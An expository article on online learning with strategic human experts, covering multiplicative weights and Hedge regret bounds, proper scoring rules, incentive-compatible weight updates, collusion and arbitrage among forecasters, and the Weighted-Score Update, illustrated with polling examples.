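# Online learning from strategic experts who choose their reports and their effort

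## Experts, weights, regret and self-interest

Online learning from strategic experts draws on both learning theory and game theory. In each round, a learner makes a forecast by combining the forecasts of several experts. It gives more weight to experts with good records, and must account for experts who want that weight. In the older problem this builds on, prediction with expert advice, the experts have no interests of their own. According to *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014), Thomas Cover solved that problem for two experts in 1965, and Littlestone and Warmuth, and independently Vovk, later set out the general framework. Roughgarden and Schrijvers introduced self-interested experts in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017).

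The motivating example is election polling. Pollsters use different methods, reach different people and rarely agree. The website FiveThirtyEight collected their polls, weighted each pollster by past performance and some other factors, and based its forecast on the weighted average. It also published its ratings of the pollsters, and a pollster with a low rating could lose future business. In a simplified version, each race is one round, and each pollster states a probability that a particular candidate will win.

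### One round

There are K experts and T rounds. The outcome y of a round is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if not. Each round runs as follows.

1. Each expert i forms a private belief bᵢ, the probability that it really assigns to outcome 1.
2. Each expert sends the learner a report pᵢ, which may or may not equal bᵢ.
3. The learner makes its own forecast q from the reports and the current weights.
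4. The outcome y becomes known.
5. The learner suffers a loss ℓ(q, y), a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for worse forecasts, and works out the loss ℓ(pᵢ, y) of each expert.
6. The learner uses those losses to set new weights.

The classical problem has no step 1, because honest experts report what they believe. In step 3, the learner can either average the reports, as a poll aggregator does, or pick one expert at random, with probability equal to that expert's share of the total weight, and adopt its report. Usually the learner sees every report (full information). Under bandit feedback, it sees only the report of the expert it picked. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) gives the example of a learner who each day invites one of K weather forecasters to predict rain and does not hear from the others.

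### Regret and the two standard updates

The theory makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from. An adversary may even choose them to embarrass the learner, so no method can promise a small total loss. What a method can promise is a total not much larger than that of the best single expert, whom nobody can identify until the end. The gap is the regret:

R = Σₜ ℓ(qₜ, yₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓ(pᵢₜ, yₜ)

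A learner has "no regret" if R grows more slowly than T, so that the average gap per round shrinks to zero. Following the majority of experts fails this test because the majority may be wrong in every round, as Arora, Hazan and Kale note in their survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012).

The standard remedy is to start every expert at weight 1 and shrink the weights in proportion to the damage. Two versions are in common use, and both have a learning rate η that sets how strongly one round counts:

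Multiplicative weights: new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − ηℓᵢ)

Hedge: new wᵢ = wᵢ × exp(−ηℓᵢ)

Suppose three pollsters report probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 that a candidate will win, and the candidate wins. The loss is the squared gap between report and outcome. We set η to 0.5, far higher than usual, to make the change in the weights easy to see.

| Pollster | Report | Loss | Weight (multiplicative) | Share | Weight (Hedge) | Share |
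|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 38.3% | 0.995 | 37.6% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.920 | 35.5% | 0.923 | 34.9% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.680 | 26.2% | 0.726 | 27.5% |

With equal weights, the aggregator's forecast was 0.57. If the pollsters made the same three reports in the next race, multiplicative weights would move it to 0.61. The two updates barely differ when ηℓ is small, because exp(−ηℓ) is then close to 1 − ηℓ.

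The proof that multiplicative weights works is short enough to sketch, and it turns on the total weight. That total starts at K. In each round it shrinks by the factor 1 − η × (the learner's expected loss), so after T rounds it is at most K × exp(−ηL), where L is the learner's total expected loss. It is also at least the weight of the best expert alone, which is at least (1 − η) to the power L*, where L* is that expert's total loss. Putting the two bounds together and taking logarithms gives, for η up to ½,

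L ≤ L* + ηL* + (ln K)/η

Since L* cannot exceed T, the regret is at most ηT + (ln K)/η. The first term is large when the learning rate η is high, because the learner overreacts to single rounds, and the second is large when η is low, because the learner takes too long to drop bad experts. Setting η = √(ln K / T) balances the two terms and gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln K). Seldin (2025) derives a bound of √(2T ln K) for Hedge in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. With three experts, this bound is about 47 over a thousand rounds, or 0.047 a round, and less than 0.005 a round over a hundred thousand rounds.

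No learner can improve on that order of growth for losses in general. Seldin's textbook gives the standard argument: if fair coin flips decide every loss, any learner has an expected loss of T/2, while the luckiest of K experts can be expected to lose less than that by roughly √(½T ln K). Regret can be smaller for some losses. With squared error, a learner that averages the reports with a well-chosen η can keep its regret on the order of ln K, however long the game lasts. Finding exactly optimal play is harder. Gravin and colleagues solved a version with three experts and conjectured a simple worst-case pattern for any number of experts. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, proved that with six or more experts, no fixed pattern based only on the experts' ranking is always the worst case.

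### Losses that favour the true belief

The bounds of order √(T ln K) hold for any loss between 0 and 1, while the much smaller bound of order ln K needs a special loss such as squared error. The choice of loss matters a good deal more once experts care about their losses. The two standard choices here are squared error, also called quadratic loss, (p − y)², and absolute loss, |p − y|. A loss is proper if an expert minimizes its expected loss by reporting its belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Such losses or scores are usually called proper scoring rules. The quadratic rule dates to Glenn Brier's work in 1950, and the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the general idea from meteorology to economics, where researchers use these rules to elicit people's beliefs.

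That quadratic loss is strictly proper takes two lines to show. An expert with belief b who reports p expects a loss of

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = p² − 2bp + b
= (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The expert's report p does not affect b(1 − b), and the square is zero only when p = b. The square is also the expected loss that a false report adds, and it is small when p is close to b, so a proper loss makes honesty the best policy only for an expert with no stronger motive. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who serve the public and who report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike being surprised by rain. Under quadratic loss, that exaggeration adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected loss per forecast, which a forecaster might well accept to keep an audience happy.

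With absolute loss, by contrast, the expected loss is b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + (1 − 2b)p. This is linear in p, so the best report is 0 if b is below ½ and 1 if it is above. A pollster who thinks the candidate has a 60% chance minimizes expected loss by reporting 100%. According to Roughgarden and Schrijvers, FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error in 2017. This probably distorted reports less than the formula suggests, because absolute loss rewards experts for reporting the median of their belief. For a yes-or-no outcome that median is always 0 or 1, but polls estimate vote shares, and the median of a belief about a vote share is a sensible estimate.

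### What the experts choose

A pollster who knows how the aggregator sets its weights has three decisions to make, but most models in this field let the expert make only one or two.

One is what to report, given what it believes. This is the decision that the theory has studied most.

Experts also choose how much effort to put into forming an accurate belief. In a close race, a random sample of 400 voters has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and halving the error takes 1,600 interviews. The aggregator may know the sample size, but it cannot see how hard the polling firm tried to reach people who did not answer the phone. Models of strategic reporting mostly assume that experts have beliefs without spending effort to form them. Effort comes up instead as an argument for rules that make honesty optimal. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online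 Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, worry that experts will spend their effort on modelling competitors when they could be improving their predictions. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, add that an expert with no reason to strategise may put the effort saved into better-informed beliefs. That may happen, but an honest-reporting rule only removes a competing use of the pollster's time and does not pay for more interviews.

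The remaining decision is which future rounds to care about. Frongillo and colleagues describe an expert in round t by a list of values, one for each later round, and assume that it maximises

Σ (value of round s) × (its share of the weight in round s), summed over all s > t

A myopic expert cares only about the next round. A forward-looking expert also cares about later rounds, and may value them all equally or discount distant ones. It may also care only about its standing after the last round, like a pollster whose contract comes up for renewal when the season ends. Komiyama and colleagues call this last type an "all's well that ends well" expert. They also observe that a designer doesn't need to know how much an expert values each round. If honest reporting is optimal for an expert who cares about just one future round, whichever round that is, then it is optimal for an expert who cares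 about any combination of them.

### Weight or share of weight

The literature is divided on what an expert wants more of, and that formula assumes one answer. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers, an expert wants a larger unnormalised weight, the raw number in the table's "weight" columns. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, by Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), an expert wants a larger normalised weight, which is its share of the total weight and also its chance of selection when the learner picks one expert at random.

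An expert's raw weight and its share of the total weight can move in opposite directions. Raw weights never rise under these updates, and Pollster A's fell from 1 to 0.995, but its share rose from 33.3% to 38.3%. If B and C had also reported 0.9, A's raw weight would still have fallen to 0.995, but its share would have stayed at 33.3%.

For a designer the difference is large. Under multiplicative weights an expert's expected raw weight is its old weight times (1 − η × its expected loss), so an expert who wants raw weight simply wants a low expected loss, and any strictly proper loss makes honesty its best policy. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove the general statement: honesty is always optimal exactly when the factor that multiplies the weight is itself a proper scoring rule. This remains true, they show, when experts collude to raise their combined weight. The share, by contrast, is a fraction:

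new share of i = wᵢ(1 − ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − ηℓⱼ)

An expert's share is its raw weight divided by the total raw weight of all experts. Its own report affects both the numerator and the denominator, while its rivals' losses, which depend on the outcome, affect the denominator. The same raw weight gives an expert a larger share when its rivals have done badly, so it has a reason to shift its report towards the outcome that would hurt them. Freeman and colleagues construct a case in which an expert gains by doing this, even under quadratic loss.

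Freeman and colleagues defend their choice by noting that doubling every expert's raw weight would not change anyone's influence on the forecast, so it should leave nobody better off. That argument seems decisive for influence but less clearly right for reputation. A client who treats a pollster's published rating as a grade, without checking other pollsters' ratings, is responding to something closer to the raw weight. Still, many rewards in forecasting are relative. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting contest, gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of "Superforecasters" and perks such as paid conference travel. Later work has mostly followed Freeman and colleagues in modelling influence or the chance of selection. One example is *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023), in which the learner picks several experts in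 each round.

### Regret against beliefs

Self-interest also makes the regret guarantee less useful. The bound of order √(T ln K) still holds when experts misreport, because its proof assumes nothing about how they choose their reports. But the bound only compares the learner with the expert whose reports did best, and all the experts' reports may be bad.

Suppose the aggregator sets weights by absolute loss but judges its own forecasts by quadratic loss. Every pollster believes, correctly, that the candidate in each race has a 60% chance of winning, and each reports 1 because that minimises expected absolute loss. The aggregator averages these reports, so it also forecasts 1. Its expected quadratic loss is 0.4 per race, compared with 0.24 if the pollsters had reported their beliefs. Over a thousand races, its expected loss is 160 higher than it would have been with honest reports, but its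 ordinary regret is zero because its forecasts match the pollsters' reports.

The measure that does show it is belief regret, which puts beliefs in the place of reports in the benchmark:

belief regret = Σₜ ℓ(qₜ, yₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓ(bᵢₜ, yₜ)

The learner never sees the beliefs bᵢₜ, so it cannot compute belief regret or minimise it directly. Komiyama and colleagues remark that a learner cannot guarantee low belief regret if its experts misreport wildly. The learner can avoid this problem by using an incentive-compatible rule, under which an expert's best policy is always to report its belief. Reports then match beliefs, so any bound on ordinary regret also holds for belief regret.

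The argument needs only approximate honesty. If every report lies within a distance γ of the belief behind it, the quadratic loss of the report differs from that of the belief by at most 2γ, so belief regret can exceed ordinary regret by at most 2γT. Frongillo and colleagues use a rule under which γ shrinks like 1/√T, which keeps belief regret at the order of √T. Whether honesty is exact or approximate, the benchmark is the best belief that some expert actually formed, so if all the pollsters had stopped interviewing, the aggregator could have low belief regret and still forecast poorly.

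## Checking whether a weighting rule rewards false forecasts

A designer can check whether a weighting rule rewards false reports before any expert has used it. The check looks at one round from the expert's side. Let W(p, y) be the weight an expert will have in the next round if it reports p and the outcome is y. An expert with belief b expects a weight of

E(p) = b × W(p, 1) + (1 − b) × W(p, 0)

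The designer finds the report p that maximizes E. The rule is incentive-compatible if and only if that report is p = b for every belief b, whatever the other experts report. W can be an expert's raw weight or its share of the total, and a rule that passes for one can fail for the other. The check assumes myopic experts.

### Absolute loss

Take multiplicative weights with absolute loss, and let experts want raw weight. An expert whose weight is now 1 expects a new weight of 1 minus η times its expected loss:

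E(p) = 1 − ηb − η(1 − 2b)p

Like the expected loss, this is a straight line in p, so the best report is again 0 or 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example of two experts with equal weight and beliefs of 0.49 and 1. The line slopes slightly downwards for the first expert, so its best report is 0. The second expert reports 1. The average belief is 0.745, which favours outcome 1, but the learner receives one report of 0 and one of 1 and has to break a tie.

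With a learning rate of η = 0.1, reporting 0 raises the first expert's expected weight only slightly, from 0.95002 to 0.95100, or about 0.1%. Lowering η shrinks this gain but doesn't fix the problem. The peak stays in the same place because η scales the slope of the line without changing its sign.

Gneiting (2009) notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that squared error suits forecasts of a mean, which for a yes-or-no event is the probability itself. He advises telling forecasters the scoring function in advance, or naming the quantity wanted and scoring it with a function that fits. The wrong function can reward bad forecasts. For example, absolute percentage error, which businesses often use, favours forecasts that are far too low.

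### Which updates pass

Roughgarden and Schrijvers' general result, that honesty is optimal exactly when the update is a proper scoring rule, has a very short proof. Suppose the learner multiplies an expert's weight w by a positive factor f(p, y), which depends only on that expert's report and the outcome. Then

E(p) = w × [b × f(p, 1) + (1 − b) × f(p, 0)]

Earlier rounds have already fixed w, so the expert chooses p to maximise the bracket, which is the expected score of an expert with belief b under the scoring rule f. The update is incentive-compatible when the bracket is largest at p = b for every b, which is also the definition of a proper scoring rule. The update is therefore incentive-compatible if and only if f is proper. The same equivalence holds for the strict versions, in which the true belief is the only best report.

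The designer can use any bounded proper score, because multiplying a score by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which report maximizes the expected score. If f runs from 0 to 1, the factor 1 + η(f − 1) is a rescaling of this kind, so the designer can set η to suit the regret bound without changing the incentives. The logarithmic score doesn't work because weights have to stay positive and finite, and that score is minus infinity for an expert who assigned zero probability to an event that then happened.

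Multiplicative weights with quadratic loss passes, because quadratic loss is strictly proper and the factor 1 − ηℓ only rescales it.

Hedge does not pass, even with quadratic loss and experts who want only raw weight, as Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) point out in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*. Its factor, exp(−ηℓ), is not a rescaled version of the loss. Setting the slope of E to zero gives

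ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(b / (1 − b)) + η(2p − 1)

so the best report is always a little more extreme than the belief. An expert who believes 80% should report about 81% when η is 0.1, and 85% when η is 0.5. The exponential flattens out as losses grow, so a large error costs less than its size would suggest, and the expert has a reason to gamble.

### Experts who collude

In extending this result to groups that collude and share their gains, Roughgarden and Schrijvers take a group's aim to be the sum of its members' expected weights, with each member's expectation worked out from that member's own belief:

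Σᵢ wᵢ × [bᵢ × f(pᵢ, 1) + (1 − bᵢ) × f(pᵢ, 0)]

Each report appears in only one term, so the group does best by maximising every term separately, which means every member reports honestly. This holds even though all the members are forecasting the same event, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Roughgarden and Schrijvers find this surprising and contrast it with auctions, where good results tend to break down once bidders collude.

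A strictly proper score can reward false reports when experts aim to maximize their combined payment. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) study experts who are paid by such a score and pool their payments. They prove that for a yes-or-no event, experts who disagree can choose a single probability to report together and earn more in total than they would by reporting honestly, whichever outcome occurs. Economists call this riskless profit arbitrage.

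Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) give an example in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*. Three forecasters believe the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%, and each earns 1 minus the squared gap between their report and the outcome.

| Reports | Group's total if it rains | Group's total if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 90% (honest) | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 |

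The group gains 0.14 whether or not the event happens. This gain is the sum of the squared distances between the three beliefs and 60%, so groups that disagree more can gain more. The forecasters don't have to report exactly 60%, because any shared report from 54.6% to 63.7% guarantees the group a gain.

Both theorems are correct. The sum that Roughgarden and Schrijvers use falls from 2.42 to 2.28 when everyone reports 60%, because each forecaster expects a lower score for itself. But each forecaster also expects the group's total score to rise by 0.14, which matters to a group that divides the total among its members. Likewise, under multiplicative weights with quadratic loss, three experts who each start with a weight of 1 and collude in this way end up with a combined weight 0.14η higher than if they had reported honestly, whichever outcome occurs. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't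 protect the learner from experts who can make side payments. The experts don't need to know about the scheme. Chun and Shachter point out that an intermediary such as a web portal could collect honest forecasts, submit one combined forecast in everyone's name, pay each forecaster what their honest forecast would have earned and keep the difference.

Neyman and Roughgarden mention that the learner can no longer tell whether the experts agreed, combine their views in its own way, or track which of them is accurate. The last problem matters most in online learning because experts who always submit the same report incur the same losses, so their weights relative to one another never change.

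Neyman and Roughgarden also found a payment rule that makes arbitrage impossible. Chun and Shachter had thought such a rule unlikely to exist. Each of the m experts receives its own quadratic score, minus (m − 1)² times the quadratic score of the other experts' average report, plus a constant times the probability that this average gave to the actual outcome. An expert cannot influence the last two terms, so honesty remains its only best policy when it acts alone. With these terms, a group's total payment depends on its members' reports only through their average. A suitable constant then ensures that any shift in the average that raises the total under one outcome lowers it under the other. However, the rule sets payments for a single forecast and has no regret guarantee for a learner that uses it to set weights.

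### Experts who want a larger share

When experts want a larger share of the total weight, multiplicative weights fails the check even with quadratic loss. To put numbers on the example that Freeman and colleagues construct, suppose there are three experts, each with a weight of 1, and η is 0.1. Expert A believes that the chance of outcome 1 is 0.5, and both rivals report 0. A's expected share is

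E(p) = ½ × (1 − 0.1(1 − p)²) / (2.8 − 0.1(1 − p)²) + ½ × (1 − 0.1p²) / (3 − 0.1p²)

The denominators differ because the rivals' weights depend on the outcome. Each rival's weight drops to 0.9 if the outcome is 1, because its forecast was completely wrong, and stays at 1 if the outcome is 0. An honest A ends up with a raw weight of 0.975 in both cases, which is 35.1% of the total after outcome 1 and 32.8% after outcome 0.

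A's best report depends on how much a small increase in its raw weight adds to its share. The gain per unit of raw weight is the rivals' combined weight divided by the square of the total weight. After outcome 1, the rivals' weight is 10% lower than after outcome 0, but the square of the total is about 13% lower, so the same small increase adds roughly 3% more to A's share than it would after outcome 0. A therefore gives up a little accuracy if the outcome is 0 to gain some if it is 1, and its best report is about 0.508.

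The best report depends on the number of rivals. With a hundred rivals who all report 0, it would be about 0.526. With only one rival, the two effects nearly cancel, and the best report is just below 0.5. Freeman and colleagues therefore use at least three experts in their example.

This failure is much milder than the one under absolute loss. Reporting 0.508 raises A's expected share by less than two millionths, and only if A predicts its rivals' reports correctly. The distortion also shrinks with the learning rate, η. Frongillo and colleagues prove that an update they call Multiplicative Weights, which Mortazavi and colleagues identify as Hedge, is approximately truthful, and that no sensible report differs from the belief by more than 4η. With three experts and 100,000 rounds, the usual learning rate is about 0.0033, so this limit is about 0.013. Under absolute loss, an expert may misreport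 by almost 0.5 at any learning rate.

Freeman and colleagues construct a similar example for gradient descent, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* describes the flaw as typical of the two main families of online learning algorithms, online mirror descent and follow-the-regularised-leader. Making each expert's new share a linear function of its own loss fixes the flaw.

Collusion is also a problem. A conference reviewer of Roughgarden and Schrijvers's paper suspected that their result on groups would fail if weights had to sum to one. Chun and Shachter's work supports this suspicion. They examined rules that pay each expert its own score minus a weighted average of everyone's scores. The payments always sum to zero, so all the experts together cannot gain, but any smaller group of two or more can profit at the expense of the rest whenever its members disagree.

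### The price of selfishness under absolute loss

Suppose again that experts want raw weight, and that the learner's own forecasts are judged by absolute loss. The learner could score the experts with a proper score to get honest reports, even though this score differs from the loss it cares about. Roughgarden and Schrijvers asked how much worse the learner's forecasts would be as a result.

The learner's loss is expressed as a multiple of the best expert's loss, which is computed from that expert's beliefs. The multiples describe the worst case over a long run, with a learning rate that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. A deterministic learner predicts 0 or 1, whichever has more weighted support, while a randomised learner can also give any probability in between.

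With honest experts, the best possible multiple of the best expert's loss is 2 for a deterministic learner and 1 for a randomised one. A deterministic learner cannot do better than 2 because an adversary can make it wrong in all T rounds. If one expert always reports 0 and another always reports 1, exactly one is wrong each round, so the better of the two has a loss of at most T/2.

| Learner | How it scores experts | Multiple is at least | Multiple is at most |
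|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Absolute loss | 4 | 4 |
| Deterministic | Spherical score | 2.2 | 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41 |
| Randomised | Quadratic (Brier) score | 1.125 | 2.62 |

The 4 comes from the same pair of experts. One always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the learner's prediction. Since absolute loss leads experts to round their beliefs, these reports are consistent with many beliefs. Suppose every correct report comes from an expert who was certain, and every wrong report from an expert who was nearly undecided. The belief behind a wrong report then has a loss of only about ½. The learner loses T, the two experts' beliefs together lose about T/2, and the better expert's beliefs lose at most about T/4. The multiple cannot be worse than 4, because rounding at most doubles an expert's loss and the learner's loss is at most about twice that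 of the best expert's reports.

The spherical score gives honest reports and a better guarantee. If s = |p − y| is the expert's absolute loss, the learner multiplies the expert's weight by

1 − η × (1 − (1 − s) / √(p² + (1 − p)²))

Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove the bound by tracking the total weight, as in the standard proof for multiplicative weights. The square root is never below 1/√2, so the score is never above √2 × (1 − s). When the learner is wrong, the weighted average of 1 − s is at most ½, so the total weight shrinks by a fraction of at least η(1 − √2/2). The square root is also never above 1, so an expert's weight falls no faster than under absolute loss. Comparing the two rates gives a multiple of 1 / (1 − √2/2), which equals 2 + √2.

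For the randomised learner, Roughgarden and Schrijvers use the Brier score. Their formula simplifies to a factor of 1 − ηs², which is multiplicative weights with quadratic loss. If the learner forecast the weighted average, its losses could add up while the weights hardly changed, because quadratic loss is very small for experts who are confident and nearly right. An expert who reports 0.99 when the outcome is 1 has an absolute loss of 0.01 but a quadratic loss of only 0.0001. The learner therefore rounds its average to 0 when it is below 0.382, and to 1 when it is above 0.618.

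The threshold balances two cases. When the learner rounds to the wrong side, its loss is 1 and the experts' average absolute loss is at least 0.618, so the total weight falls by a fraction of at least η × 0.618², or 0.382η. When the learner does not round, its loss ℓ is at least 0.382, so the total weight falls by a fraction of at least ηℓ², which is no less than 0.382ηℓ. In both cases the total weight falls by a fraction of at least 0.382η for each unit of the learner's loss, so the multiple is 1/0.382, or about 2.62.

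### The scoring rule gap

These guarantees are all worse than those available with honest experts, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Consider first a score that treats the two outcomes symmetrically. Let f(x) be the score of an expert who gave probability x to the outcome that occurred, scaled so that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The scoring rule gap is

γ = f(½) − ½

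Every strictly proper score has f(½) > ½, because an expert with a belief of ½ receives f(½) for certain by reporting ½ and averages ½ by reporting 0 or 1, and honesty must be strictly better. A learner that elicits honest reports must therefore favour an expert who always reports ½ over one who reports only 0 or 1 and is right half the time, even though the learner's own loss function, absolute loss, rates them equally.

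An adversary can exploit this with three experts. Suppose the learner is deterministic, sets η = 0.01, and uses the Brier score, for which γ = ¼.

1. For 800 rounds, A reports ½, B reports 0 and C reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the learner's prediction. A favours neither side, so B and C decide the prediction. Whenever one of them is wrong it loses weight, the learner follows the other, and the other is then wrong. At the end, A, B and C each have an absolute loss of 400, and the learner has a loss of 800. But A now has about seven and a half times as much weight as B.
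2. For the next 100 rounds, A reports 1, B reports 0 and C reports ½, and the outcome is always 0. The learner follows A, because A has more weight than B, and is wrong every time.

The learner has now lost 900 and B has lost 400, so the learner's loss is 2.25 times B's loss. In general, Roughgarden and Schrijvers obtain a multiple of 2 + 1/⌈1/γ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The spherical score has a smaller gap, γ ≈ 0.207, which gives the 2.2 in the table. The adversary could raise the multiple to 2.5 with the same experts by extending the second stage by about 100 rounds, because at this learning rate A stays ahead of B for that long.

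Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that scoring the two outcomes differently can also make the learner stick with the wrong expert for too long, because two experts with opposite reports can be wrong equally often and still end up with different weights.

Randomising lowers the regret but doesn't make it vanish. Whenever the deterministic learner is wrong, at least half of the weighted support is on the wrong side, so a randomised learner has an expected loss of at least ½ in that round. Over the 900 rounds its expected loss is at least 450, compared with B's 400. The adversary can lengthen both stages in proportion, which keeps the average regret at or above 50/900, or about 0.056, per round. A smaller learning rate η doesn't bring the regret down to zero, because the gap comes from the score, not from η. No incentive-compatible rule of this kind can have vanishing regret under absolute loss.

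How much this matters depends on whether anyone should measure an expert's beliefs by absolute loss. Another conference reviewer doubted it and asked for a natural setting in which people would use an improper loss for yes-or-no forecasts. One candidate is a learner that must choose between two options. If it chooses option 1 with probability q, its absolute loss is its probability of choosing wrongly. But an expert who believes that option 1 is right with probability 0.6 would choose it every time. If the benchmark were the number of wrong choices made by an expert who always picks the likelier option, the learner would need exactly the rounded reports that absolute loss encourages, and the ordinary regret bound of order √(T ln K) would apply. The impossibility result holds for a stricter benchmark, which gives experts credit for doubts that would not have changed their decisions.

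### Rules that allow false reports

In most of game theory, the revelation principle implies that a designer can't get a better multiple by letting experts misreport than by using an honest rule. Suppose rule A works well when experts report strategically. The designer can build a rule B that asks for their true beliefs, works out what each expert would have reported to A, and feeds those reports into A. No expert has a reason to lie under B, and B performs exactly as well as A, so any limit on honest rules applies to all rules.

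Roughgarden and Schrijvers explain why the argument fails here. An expert's report determines the expert's next weight and also goes into the learner's current prediction. Under the absolute-loss rule, the experts with beliefs of 0.49 and 1 report 0 and 1, which gives the learner a tie. Under an honest rule, they could report their beliefs and have their weights updated as though they had reported 0 and 1. But the honest rules covered by the impossibility proof predict from the weighted average of the reports, which here is 0.745, so this rule would predict 1. Its weights would match those of the absolute-loss rule, but its predictions would differ. A limit on honest rules therefore doesn't directly imply a limit on other rules.

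Roughgarden and Schrijvers therefore prove the result for these rules separately. They write ρ(b) for the best report of an expert with belief b and assume each belief has a single best report. Their proof covers two kinds of rule.

In one kind, ρ is not strictly increasing, so some belief b₁ leads to a report at least as high as a larger belief b₂ does. Absolute loss is an example, with either multiplicative weights or Hedge, because all beliefs below ½ lead to a report of 0. When two beliefs lead to the same report, the learner cannot tell them apart, and the adversary can assign the expert whichever belief turned out to be closer to the outcome. A deterministic learner's multiple is then at least 2 + (b₂ − b₁).

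In the other kind, ρ is continuous and strictly increasing, as it is for an expert who always exaggerates somewhat. If the learner scores reports with f, an expert with belief b in effect receives the score f(ρ(b), y). This combined score is strictly proper as a function of b, because ρ(b) is the expert's best report. It therefore has a gap of its own or treats the two outcomes differently, and the adversary can adapt the earlier constructions with somewhat different constants. If ρ also leads an expert to report ½ when their belief is not ½, one expert with a well-chosen belief is enough to push the multiple above 2.

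As with honest rules, a multiple above 2 for deterministic learners means that randomised learners cannot have vanishing regret. Mortazavi and colleagues call the restrictions on this result mild, and the standard updates do satisfy them. The restrictions exclude rules for which ρ increases strictly but jumps, and rules that base an expert's new weight partly on other experts' reports. In the published version of their paper, Roughgarden and Schrijvers also left open how much the gap between the upper and lower bounds could be narrowed, and whether a learner could achieve no regret when experts care about their weight relative to others.

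## Choosing weights when every forecast is visible

Multiplicative weights rewards false reports because the learner divides each expert's weight by the total, and the total depends on the outcome. An update that keeps the total constant needs no division. Freeman and colleagues found one by treating weight as money that the experts bet with. For myopic experts and a proper loss, their rule makes honesty optimal and keeps regret to at most 2√(T ln K), the same bound as multiplicative weights. The learner must see every report in every round, and the honesty guarantee doesn't cover forward-looking experts.

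### Betting with weight

In a wagering mechanism, each expert reports a probability and stakes some money on it. The organiser shares out the pot once the outcome is known. Lambert and colleagues introduced the idea in 2008 as a way to collect a group's beliefs without financial risk to the organiser. In their weighted-score version, expert i stakes aᵢ and gets back

aᵢ × (1 − ℓᵢ + ℓ̄), where ℓ̄ = Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ

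Here ℓ̄ is the stake-weighted average loss. An expert profits if its own loss is below that average. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the payment is never negative, and so no expert can lose more than its stake.

The organiser always breaks even. The payments add up to Σaᵢ − Σaᵢℓᵢ + ℓ̄Σaᵢ, and the last two terms cancel because of how ℓ̄ is defined.

To see why honesty is optimal, note that an expert's own loss enters the formula twice, once directly and once through the average. If the stakes sum to 1, collecting those terms gives

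payment to i = aᵢ × (1 − (1 − aᵢ)ℓᵢ + Σ aⱼℓⱼ), with the sum taken over the other experts

The payment is linear in the expert's own loss, with the same slope, −aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), for every outcome. The rivals' losses depend on the outcome, but they enter the formula as a separate added term that the expert's report cannot change. The expert therefore maximises its expected payment by minimising its expected loss, which under a proper loss means reporting its belief.

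Freeman and colleagues turn such a wagering mechanism into a learner by using each expert's current share of the weight as its stake and the payment as its next share. The shares still sum to one because the organiser breaks even. Mortazavi and colleagues point out the converse: if an incentive-compatible learner computes the new shares from only the current shares, the reports and the outcome, its update is a truthful wagering mechanism that breaks even and never pays a negative amount. Finding incentive-compatible learners of this kind is therefore the same problem as finding wagering mechanisms with these properties.

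### The Weighted-Score Update

Staking everything in every round would penalize bad rounds too harshly. Suppose ten experts have equal shares, and one has a loss of 1 while the others have a loss of 0. Its share would drop from 10% to 1%, and a second round like that would leave it with 0.01%. It could take a very long time to recover, even if it turned out to be the best expert.

Freeman and colleagues therefore let each expert stake only a fraction η of its share, at most one half, and keep the rest. Writing πᵢ for the share of expert i,

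new πᵢ = η × πᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ + ℓ̄) + (1 − η) × πᵢ
= πᵢ × (1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄))

This is called the Weighted-Score Update (WSU). With η = 0.1, the unlucky expert's share falls only to 9.1% after one bad round and 8.3% after two. Honesty is still optimal, because an expert's report doesn't affect the part of its share that it holds back.

The formula is multiplicative weights, except that it uses the expert's loss relative to the average instead of its plain loss. This removes the distortion in the earlier example, where expert A believed 0.5 and both rivals reported 0. With η = 0.1, one unit of loss now lowers A's share by 2.2 percentage points after either outcome, so A has no reason to favour one outcome over the other.

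In an example round, three experts have equal shares, η is 0.1, the reports are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the outcome is 1. If the total weight is 900 points, each expert has 300 and stakes 30. The average loss is 0.23.

| Expert | Report | Quadratic loss | Points staked | Points returned | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.04 | 30 | 35.7 | 305.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 30 | 32.1 | 302.1 |
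| C | 0.3 | 0.49 | 30 | 22.2 | 292.2 |

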